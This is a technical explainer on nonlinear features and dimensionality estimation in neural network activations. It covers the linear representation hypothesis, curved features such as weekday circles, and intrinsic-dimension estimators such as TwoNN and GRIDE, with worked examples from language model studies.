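# Measuring and interpreting nonlinear features in neural network representations

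## What makes a feature nonlinear

A neural network converts its input into a series of lists of numbers before it produces an output. Interpretability researchers study these lists to learn what information about the input they carry, and in what form. Much of this research assumes that each concept, such as the language of a text, corresponds to one straight direction in the space of possible lists. Many concepts don't fit this assumption. The term "nonlinear feature" covers both concepts stored along a curve or curved surface and concepts that no linear calculation can read out. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the days of the week lie on a circle inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that colours lie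 on a bowl-shaped surface inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

### Activation vectors and the tools for reading them

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of d numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In the smallest version of GPT-2, d is 768. Each layer adds an update to the vector from the layer below (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The vector at layer 10 is therefore the starting vector plus ten updates. Geometrically, an activation vector is a point in a d-dimensional activation space.

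A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, together with the part of the activation vector that encodes it, though this definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron (a single unit of the network). They used the third, which they acknowledged was slightly circular.

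One tool researchers use to look for features is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activation vectors. A linear probe can only multiply each number in the vector by a fixed weight, add up the results and add a constant. If it predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the information is present in a simple form, but the network may not use it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats whether a representation forms and whether the network uses it as separate claims that need separate evidence.

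Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activation vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the top two or three directions often gives the first picture of a feature's shape. Jeffrey Elman used PCA as early as 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence.

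A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a learned dictionary. The dictionary has far more atoms than the vector has dimensions. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active atoms. Researchers then try to interpret the atoms one by one.

Activation patching tests whether part of an activation vector influences the network's output. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies that part from one run into the other, and checks whether the output shifts to match the copied part.

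### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a single word. In some sets of embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Even then, the pattern was inconsistent. Lee and colleagues recall that the GloVe embeddings solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and under 30 per cent in a larger one.

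For modern networks the idea became the linear representation hypothesis, which Engels and colleagues divide into two parts. Each concept is one-dimensional: it has a fixed direction vᵢ, and the length along that direction gives its strength fᵢ. And the whole activation vector is a sparse sum of such concepts,

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

in which nearly all the strengths are zero for any given input.

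The sum can have many more terms than x has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, in a pentagon.

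Elhage and colleagues called storing features linearly the natural format for a network and gave three reasons. First, a neuron that computes a weighted sum responds more strongly the better its input matches its weights, so simple computations already produce strengths along directions. Second, a typical layer starts with a linear map, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while any other format would need decoding. Third, a network that responds to a direction can generalise to inputs far from its training examples.

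They also sketched an alternative that packs two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 into a single number t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 10, the values x = 0.37 and y = 0.62 give t = 0.362, where the first decimal digit comes from x and the remaining digits come from y. Even at Z = 3, this packing loses less than storing only one of the numbers or their average. But they estimated that packing and unpacking would take about 36 neurons before the scheme became worthwhile, and they doubted that training would produce it.

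This argument concerns how easily a layer can read a feature, and Elhage and colleagues presented its conclusion as an intuition. It also supports only part of the hypothesis, because a layer can read two numbers from a plane in one step, just as it reads one number from a line. Ease of access therefore favours flat subspaces without favouring one dimension over two. Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, reached a similar view in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the old definition had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Linear behaviour means that the vectors of features that occur together add up, and that a feature's vector scales with its intensity. Olah thought this behaviour mattered far more, because multidimensional features would leave most interpretability methods nearly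 intact, whereas a failure of adding and scaling would reopen basic questions, such as how to read a network's weights.

### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

People use "nonlinear" in three senses. The first describes how the network computes a feature from the input. Nearly every interesting feature is nonlinear in this sense. For example, whether a review is sarcastic can't be determined from a weighted sum of its raw tokens. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, which concerns only how features map to activation vectors.

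"Nonlinear" can also describe shape. The values of a curved feature lie on a curved set, such as a circle, inside a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Finally, the word can describe readout. A feature is non-linearly encoded if no linear map of the activation vector can recover it. People who disagree about whether a network is "linear" are often using different senses of the word. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, acknowledges in a footnote that "linear" has several principled definitions and that some of them permit curved geometry.

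### Weekdays on a circle

We number the days from j = 0 for Monday to j = 6 for Sunday and place day j at the angle 2πj/7 in the plane of two perpendicular directions, u and v, in activation space. The weekday part of the activation vector is then cos(2πj/7)·u + sin(2πj/7)·v.

| Day | Angle | Along u | Along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
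| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The seven points lie in a plane but not on a single straight line, so their linear dimension is two. Their intrinsic dimension is one, because the angle alone is enough to locate any of them.

Projecting onto u alone gives Tuesday the same value as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. Tilting the direction slightly separates the pairs, but Wednesday is still next to Saturday. A linear probe can recover the pair of coordinates exactly, but it can explain at most 66 per cent of the variance in the day's number, from 0 to 6, because no weighted sum of the two coordinates climbs steadily through the week and then jumps back. A linear probe can also pick out any one day. Along the direction that points at Wednesday, Wednesday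 scores 1, Tuesday and Thursday score 0.62, and every other day scores below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Wednesday.

The weekday circle is a single two-dimensional feature, rather than two ordinary features, under a criterion from Engels and colleagues. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may split in this way. The circle does not, because a value of 1 along u forces the value along v to be 0, and a value of 0.62 leaves only 0.78 or −0.78. Rotating the axes changes these numbers but never makes the coordinates independent.

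Measured circles do not match the formula exactly. In GPT-2, the overall intensity of the weekday feature also varies and sets the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest that a cone may describe the feature better. A cone fits Olah's scaling rule, under which every point on the circle extends into a ray from zero.

### The exclusive-or of two stored bits

Suppose a network stores two yes-or-no facts, a and b, as 0 or 1 along two perpendicular directions. The four possible combinations form the corners of a square. The exclusive-or of a and b is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so the two corners where it is 1 are diagonally opposite.

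A linear classifier outputs "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. To get the exclusive-or of bits a and b right in all four cases, it would need c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 for the two "no" cases, and w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0 for the two "yes" cases. Adding the "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, but adding the "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, so no linear classifier can meet all four. The best possible score is three out of four, which the rule a + b > 0.5 achieves by missing only the case where both bits are 1. The nonlinear formula (a − b)² gets all four right, so the two bits contain all the information needed. The network could also compute the exclusive-or and store it along a third direction, where a linear probe would read it perfectly.

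The exclusive-or may not be a feature of the first network at all. A flexible enough probe will find it wherever a network stores both bits, whether or not any later layer uses it. One could equally say that the features are a and b, which are both linear. Elhage and colleagues accepted that whether features are linear depends on what one counts as a feature. This choice made a large difference in a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes told black stones from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but told "mine" from "yours" with 99 per cent. A stone's colour is in effect the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and which player that is.

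Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity to name its model, layer, feature and data. A feature y is linearly represented in a layer with activations x if some weights W and constant b make Wx + b predict y with an average error within a stated tolerance. The exclusive-or of two binary inputs, with all four input combinations equally common, fails this test at any tolerance below 25 per cent. The looser claim that *some* features are linear is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

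Storing features along straight directions does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover them accurately, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives an example in which two independent features share one dimension. Each equals 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores the difference h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout of f₁ explains half of its variance, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative values of h to zero explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 99 per cent when p is 0.01, because it fails only when both features are active. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

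Trained networks can also learn nonlinear encodings. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that read a sequence one item at a time. These networks stored several concepts in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude, like the layers of an onion, so any direction in that subspace crosses several layers. It is unclear how common such codes are in large language models. The onion example in the survey by Lee and colleagues comes from a recurrent network, and most of the survey's nonlinear examples from transformer language models are circles and spirals.

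### Sums of points on manifolds

Straight and curved features fit into one formula. A manifold, in this literature, is a smooth curve or surface on which the activation vectors for a concept approximately lie. Bhalla and colleagues define an additive mixture of manifolds, in which the activation vector is

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts i that are present.

Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold of concept i that represents the concept's current value, and fᵢ maps that point into activation space. For the word "Tuesday" in an English text, the sum might contain a point on the weekday circle and a point on a ray for English. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The general version is still a sum over concepts, but the concepts no longer have to be one-dimensional. Each manifold lies in its own flat subspace, which is two-dimensional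 for the weekdays. Superposition arises when the dimensions of these subspaces add up to more than d.

Bhalla and colleagues adopt this model because it lets them prove things, and do not claim that real networks obey it. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, and treat smoothness as a working assumption. The weekdays show why this caution is needed, since their seven names give only seven points, which do not by themselves make a curve. In the Anthropic note, Olah suggested looking between those points. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature.

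These definitions suggest an order of work. Researchers first count dimensions, because a gap between the linear and intrinsic counts is an early sign of curvature, though noise and small samples can make the estimates misleading. They then describe the shape and check that their own method did not create it. If they have labels, they can decode the concept with probes and fitted curves; otherwise, they search for features with sparse autoencoders or methods that learn whole subspaces. Next, they intervene on the feature to test whether it drives the network's behaviour, and afterwards trace how later layers compute with it. Only then can they ask whether the geometry predicts how well a network performs. That question is harder to answer because networks with different internal geometry can produce identical outputs.

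## Counting the dimensions of a representation

A representation's linear dimension is the number of independent directions its points spread over, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in it. The weekday circle has a linear dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one. The gap is wider for a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Its linear dimension is three because no plane contains it, but its intrinsic dimension is still one because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point.

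The linear dimension matters for any linear operation on the activations, such as applying a linear probe or the weights of the next layer. It also determines how much of the activation space a concept takes up. The intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities that vary independently in the data, and it equals the linear dimension when the data lie on a flat sheet.

### Measuring linear dimension

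A researcher runs the network on P inputs and stacks the activation vectors from one layer into a table with P rows and Q columns, one column for each neuron (here, each coordinate of the activation vector). After subtracting each column's mean, PCA gives a list of eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which are the variances along the principal directions. The usual summary is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

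If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. Adding an eleventh, tiny eigenvalue barely changes it, whereas a count of the non-zero eigenvalues would rise to 11.

The effective rank is a similar measure that uses entropy. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives shares pᵢ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). It also equals 10 for ten equal eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues are unequal, it is higher than the participation ratio because small eigenvalues count for more. Some researchers calculate the shares from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues, and this raises the result further. A cruder method counts the principal directions needed to explain a fixed percentage of the variance, often 99 per cent.

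These measures can disagree widely about the same points:

| Set of points | Variances | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Directions for 99% of variance | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Helix with many turns | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The same helix, stretched lengthwise | 5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 3 | 1 |
| Solid, cigar-shaped cloud | 5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 3 | 3 |

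The stretched helix and the solid cloud have the same variances, so no linear measure can distinguish them. The cloud's participation ratio is also lower than its intrinsic dimension, because the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with low variance. The strict count of directions can't be lower than the intrinsic dimension, since a set can't have more independent coordinates than the flat space around it.

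### Why small samples lower the participation ratio

The participation ratio of a sample is usually too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the size of the error:

1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

Here "naive" is the value calculated directly from the table, and "true" is the value for unlimited inputs and neurons.

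The rule is easiest to understand if every activation vector has length 1 and we ignore the subtraction of the means. One divided by the participation ratio is then the average squared dot product over all P² pairs of inputs. P of these pairs match an input with itself and always have a dot product of 1, so they add P/P² = 1/P to the average, whatever the geometry. Each dot product is also a sum over Q neurons, and squaring it multiplies every neuron's term by itself and by every other term. The products of a term with itself add about 1/Q. The products that involve different inputs and different neurons add about one divided by the true participation ratio.

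Suppose that P is 1,000, Q is 4,096 and the true value is 500. The rule gives 0.001 + 0.00024 + 0.002 = 0.00324, so the naive estimate is about 308. With only 100 inputs, it would be about 82.

The 1/Q term applies when the recorded neurons are a sample from a much larger population, as in brain recordings. A language model's layer has a fixed number of coordinates, and the researcher can record them all. If 500 is the value for the complete layer, the 1/Q term disappears and 1,000 inputs give an estimate of 333, which is low only because there are too few inputs.

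Solving the rule for the true value is reliable only when the true value is large, all inputs produce vectors of similar length and all neurons have similar overall activity. If a minority of inputs produce much longer vectors than the rest, a sample of 1,000 inputs may have an effective size of only 500.

Chun and colleagues instead remove the self-products. The top and bottom of the participation ratio can both be written as averages of products of activations, with indices for the inputs and the neurons. Their estimator averages only over terms in which the input indices all differ and the neuron indices all differ. Because the researcher samples different inputs independently, these averages are correct on average for both the top and the bottom. Dividing one by the other brings back a small bias, which is usually negligible. The calculation doesn't need to loop over every allowed combination,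 because a sum over unequal indices equals the full sum minus the terms with repeats. For two indices, this is

Σ rᵢⱼ (i ≠ j) = Σ rᵢⱼ (all i, j) − Σ rᵢᵢ.

Subtracting the column means requires up to four distinct inputs at a time, so the full expressions are longer. A row-only version corrects for the limited number of inputs but not for the limited number of neurons.

On artificial data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues then tested a Llama 3 base model on 483 sentences in each of nine languages, using the 4,096-dimensional vector at the last token. As they reduced the number of sentences, the naive estimate fell, while the row-only and full corrections stayed nearly constant. Correcting only for neurons didn't improve on the naive estimate, as expected when the whole layer is available. With a tenth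 of the sentences, the naive estimate was far too low in every layer but still followed the broad pattern of rises and falls, while the corrected estimate revealed finer differences between layers. Because nobody knows the true dimension of these representations, the Llama test can show that the corrected estimate is stable, but the evidence that it is accurate comes from the artificial data.

### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

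Intrinsic dimension requires a different approach, because a helix and a solid cloud can have the same variances. Most methods rely on distances between nearby points. A small enough piece of a smooth manifold is almost flat, so how points fill it depends on the manifold's own dimension.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which estimates the intrinsic dimension D using only each point's distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second-nearest. The volume of a D-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power D, so the ball that reaches the nearest neighbour has a volume V₁ proportional to r₁ᴰ, and the shell between the two neighbours has a volume V₂ proportional to r₂ᴰ − r₁ᴰ.

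If the points lie at random with constant density, V₁ and V₂ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, like the gaps between clicks of a Geiger counter. The ratio of two such quantities exceeds any number s with probability 1/(1 + s). Writing μ for r₂/r₁, the ratio V₂/V₁ equals μᴰ − 1. Therefore

probability that μ > t = 1/(1 + tᴰ − 1) = t⁻ᴰ, for any t of 1 or more.

The density cancels out, so the method works equally well in crowded and sparse regions, provided the density is roughly constant as far as the second neighbour. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

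It follows that ln μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/D. The maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value of D that makes the observed ratios most probable, is

D = N / Σ ln μᵢ,

where N is the number of points. A mean log ratio of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. For example, the five ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.08, 1.15 and 1.24 have logarithms that add up to 0.50, and 5/0.50 = 10. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, use N − 1 in place of N to remove a small upward bias. With five points this lowers the estimate to 8, but with thousands the difference is trivial.

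Facco and colleagues originally fitted a line instead. They sorted the ratios, let F be the fraction of ratios at or below each value, and plotted −ln(1 − F) against ln μ. The plotted points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope D. A few very large ratios can tilt this line, so they recommended discarding the top 10 per cent. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, discarding them changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. For a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

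TwoNN fails on the ideal weekday circle from the previous section. Each of the seven evenly spaced points has two equally distant neighbours, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The method needs points scattered over a manifold rather than fixed at seven positions. Exact duplicates also cause problems, because they make r₁ zero.

### Larger neighbourhoods and GRIDE

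Two neighbours cover a very small region, so curvature and uneven density have little effect on the estimate, but it is sensitive to noise. Suppose the points lie on a line, with tiny random displacements in every direction. If the nearest neighbours are closer together than the size of those displacements, the points look like a solid cloud at that scale, even though they look like a line at larger distances.

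An older method, by Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel, uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. As Schulte and Rügamer (2026) give it in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, the estimate at a point x is

D(x) = (k − 1) / Σ ln(Tₖ/Tᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k − 1,

where Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour. At k = 2, this reduces to 1/ln μ for one point. Estimates at single points vary enormously when k is small, so researchers usually average their reciprocals and invert the result. At k = 2, that gives the TwoNN formula. A larger k makes each estimate steadier, but the density must then be constant over a larger region.

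GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues introduced, compares just two neighbours but lets the researcher choose which two. The ratio μ is now the distance to neighbour n₂ divided by the distance to neighbour n₁, usually with n₂ = 2n₁. Under the same assumptions as before, its probability density is

f(μ) = D(μᴰ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) · μ^((n₂ − 1)D + 1)],

where B is the beta function, a constant once n₁ and n₂ are fixed. Choosing neighbours 1 and 2 gives TwoNN again. For other choices there is generally no simple formula for the best D, so a computer finds the value that maximises

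N ln D + (n₂ − n₁ − 1) Σ ln(μᵢᴰ − 1) − (n₂ − 1)D Σ ln μᵢ.

The alternative is to keep TwoNN and discard data, since the remaining points are farther apart. Denti and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 noisy points along a three-dimensional spiral with a true intrinsic dimension of 1:

| Method | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TwoNN, all points | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
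| TwoNN, 1% of points | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN, 0.1% of points | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 100 and 200 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 250 and 500 | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
| GRIDE, neighbours 750 and 1,500 | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

GRIDE reached the right answer without discarding anything, but only with neighbourhoods that contained 30 per cent of the data. The estimate was still falling steeply between the last two settings, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to stop there. The intervals exclude the true value at every GRIDE setting in the table because they cover only random error at one scale, not the error from choosing the wrong scale. They are probably too narrow even for random error, because the calculation treats the points' ratios as independent, although nearby points share most of their 1,500 neighbours.

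Researchers normally look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimated dimension stays constant. Facco and colleagues found a plateau at dimension 2 for a noisy plane by repeatedly shrinking the sample. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) lets the neighbourhood size vary from point to point instead of fixing one scale for the whole dataset.

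The participation ratio can also measure intrinsic dimension on small patches of the data, since a short piece of a helix is nearly straight. Small patches contain few points, so the correction for sample size is essential. Chun and colleagues tested this on a noisy artificial manifold. As they shrank the patches, their corrected estimate approached the true dimension, while TwoNN was much too high and the uncorrected participation ratio was too low. Their noise correction needs two noisy measurements of the same inputs, which arise naturally in neuroscience. A language model normally gives the same activations each time it processes a text, so a second measurement would add no information.

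### The two measures in language models

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) applied both kinds of measure to Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and seven sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with twelve variable slots and 50 possible words for each slot. In one version, they chose the word for each slot independently. In the others, they chose neighbouring words jointly in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices per sentence without changing how often each word appeared. They also made a copy of each dataset with the words in every sentence shuffled.

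For each condition, they used five samples of 10,000 sentences and took the activation vector of each sentence's last token. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, and linear dimension by counting the principal directions needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance.

The intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, while the linear dimension was on the order of a thousand. The linear dimension grew in proportion to the model's width (the length of its activation vectors). Across the Pythia models, every 1,000 extra coordinates added between 360 and 460 linear dimensions for normal sentences from the template, and about 810 for ordinary text from Pythia's training data. The same increase added at most about two intrinsic dimensions. Wider models thus spread the same sentences over many more directions, but the estimated number of independent quantities barely changed.

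Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues also calculated another linear measure, the participation ratio, and got values below the intrinsic dimension. They called these results nonsensical and did not interpret them. The cigar-shaped cloud shows how this can happen even when the calculation is correct. In these models, if we keep only as many directions as the participation ratio gives, they cover just 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. The figure of a thousand therefore depends on the demanding 99 per cent threshold.

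Both dimensions increased with the number of free choices, in normal and shuffled text alike. In normal text, going from three choices to twelve raised the intrinsic dimension estimated by TwoNN by about 25, so the estimate is not simply a count of the choices. A slot with 50 possible words is one choice in the template, but those words may differ from one another in many ways inside the model.

Shuffling sharply lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear dimension. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues concluded that linear dimension reflects the surface form of text and intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. To test this, they compressed each dataset with the program gzip, which produces larger files when the wording is more varied. Across the eight conditions, the rank correlation between file size and linear dimension was at least 0.86 in seven of the nine models, and 0.47 and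 −0.50 in the other two, both small Pythia models. The correlations between file size and intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.36 to 0.05.

Intrinsic dimension can still vary with surface variety despite the near-zero correlations. More free choices increased both the file size and the intrinsic dimension, while shuffling increased the file size and reduced the intrinsic dimension. These effects largely cancel in a correlation across all eight conditions. When the researchers combined sentences of several lengths, the correlation for intrinsic dimension was 0.5 to 0.6 in the three Pythia models they plotted, compared with at least 0.9 for linear dimension. The two measures clearly respond to different things, but they separate form from meaning less cleanly than the main correlations suggest.

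### A practical recipe

Researchers commonly use a sample of 10,000 inputs. If the ratios are independent, this gives TwoNN a random error of about 2 per cent either way, compared with about 10 per cent for 400 inputs. The participation ratio needs more care because its error depends on the true value. By the rule of Chun and colleagues, an uncorrected estimate for a complete layer falls within 10 per cent of the true value only if there are at least nine times as many inputs as dimensions, or 4,500 inputs for a true value of 500. The row-only correction is the better option. Repeating the calculation on half the data is an easy check for any estimator.

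Researchers usually measure the last token, because in a model that reads from left to right only that position has access to the whole text. But the result can depend on which word comes last. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared 10,000 texts ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions. Using the 64th and 128th nearest neighbours, they found that nouns had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer of the model Qwen3-8B. These texts ended in more than 2,600 different nouns but only about 43 different prepositions. When they used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

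Vectors for texts with the same last word tend to cluster together, so GRIDE measures how one word varies with its context when the neighbourhood is smaller than the number of texts per word, and how different words are arranged when it is much larger. The switch begins when n₂ reaches the average number of texts per last word. With 10,000 texts and 100 different last words, that happens at the hundredth neighbour. Comparisons between datasets should therefore match the number of different last words, or at least stay on the same side of the switch.

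Variety in the last word may also explain some of the fall in intrinsic dimension after shuffling. The normal template sentences always end in one of 50 job names, whereas a shuffled sentence can end in any of several hundred words. Osman and colleagues found that, within the small-neighbourhood range, more variety in the last word *lowers* the intrinsic dimension. However, the fall after shuffling appeared only after about 1,000 training steps, which also fits the idea that it depends on what the model has learned.

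A sensible way to choose the scale is to run GRIDE with n₂ = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, keeping n₁ at half of n₂, and plot all the estimates. A plateau supports reporting a single number, but otherwise the result is the whole curve.

A report of a dimension should state the model, layer, token position, number of inputs, number of different last words, estimator, scale and any variance threshold. It should give linear and intrinsic estimates for the same vectors, and results for several layers, since intrinsic estimates commonly rise and then fall across a network's layers (a pattern that Schulte and Rügamer argue cannot reflect the true dimension). Checking for a few coordinates with enormous values is also worthwhile. In some layers of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, such coordinates held so much of the variance for shuffled text that fewer than 50 directions explained 99 per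 cent of it. Running the same estimator on the same number of artificial points of known dimension gives some idea of how far off the estimate could be.

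## When a dimension estimate misleads

The best-known result about intrinsic dimension is that, in a trained network, the estimate rises in the early or middle layers and falls towards the output. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers, using 500 images from each of seven categories. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate peaked at 100 to 120 between a fifth and two-fifths of the way through the network, and was often around ten at the output. In an untrained copy of one VGG network, the estimate was nearly flat across layers, so the peak seemed to come from training.

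Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found a similar early peak in transformers trained on images and proteins (*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, 2023). Cheng, Doimo and colleagues ran GRIDE on five 32-layer language models, using the last token of 20-token passages (*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, 2024). In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak was much lower for shuffled text and absent in untrained models.

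Three studies found the same rise and fall. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, tested three more language models, and Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, tested six small ones. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter model through training and found the pattern from an early checkpoint onwards.

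Cheng and colleagues interpreted the peak as a phase of abstraction, in which the model first completes a syntactic and semantic analysis of the text. In their probing experiments, accuracy at recovering a sentence's length began to drop sharply around the start of the peak, and accuracy at detecting ungrammatical or incoherent sentences reached or neared its maximum within the peak. Valeriani and colleagues had found that semantic information came together in the low-dimensional valley after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest the disagreement may come partly from method, since the earlier study averaged over tokens and used a different kind of probe.

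The probe results do not depend on the dimension estimates being correct. Baroni and colleagues also removed layers one at a time. In four of six models, removing a layer within the peak was especially likely to change the predicted next word, at least for sentences with nested or coordinated clauses. This is evidence that those layers matter, but it does not show that their dimension matters.

### Why a layer cannot raise the true dimension

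Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising part of the profile cannot show the true dimension. Their argument uses the pointwise dimension, which describes how fast the probability of finding a data point within a distance r of a point x shrinks as r shrinks. On a flat sheet, halving r leaves a quarter of the probability, so the dimension is 2. In a solid, it leaves an eighth, so the dimension is 3. If μ(x, r) is this probability, then

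d(x) = the limit of ln μ(x, r) / ln r as r approaches 0.

TwoNN, GRIDE and the Levina–Bickel method all aim to estimate this quantity.

A Lipschitz layer can preserve or lower the dimension of the data but cannot raise it. A map f is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor L. Linear maps, convolutions, standard activation functions, pooling, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Suppose μ(x, r), the probability within distance r of x, is about c·rᵈ for small r. Every point within r of x lands within Lr of f(x), so the probability within Lr of f(x) is at least c·rᵈ. With s = Lr, this minimum is (c/Lᵈ)·sᵈ. If the output dimension were above d, the probability within s of f(x) would shrink faster than sᵈ and fall below this minimum once s was small enough.

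Self-attention, the step that moves information between tokens in a transformer, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. This is a mild condition, because activations on a real dataset are bounded.

The theorem also weakens a common defence of the profile, which is that estimates can be too low and still rank the layers correctly, showing where the dimension rises. Researchers already knew that the estimators underestimate high dimensions, and Ansuini and colleagues treated anything above about 20 as a lower bound. But where the theorem applies, the true dimension does not rise, so a rise in the profile must come from changes in the size of the error between layers.

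Schulte and Rügamer tested dimension estimators on 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel method both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew as the true dimension increased. They also considered whether the rise in estimated dimension across the layers of a ResNet could come from mixing image categories that lie on separate manifolds, but estimates for single categories rose too. In three language models, GRIDE estimates rose in the early layers at neighbourhood sizes from 2 to 64.

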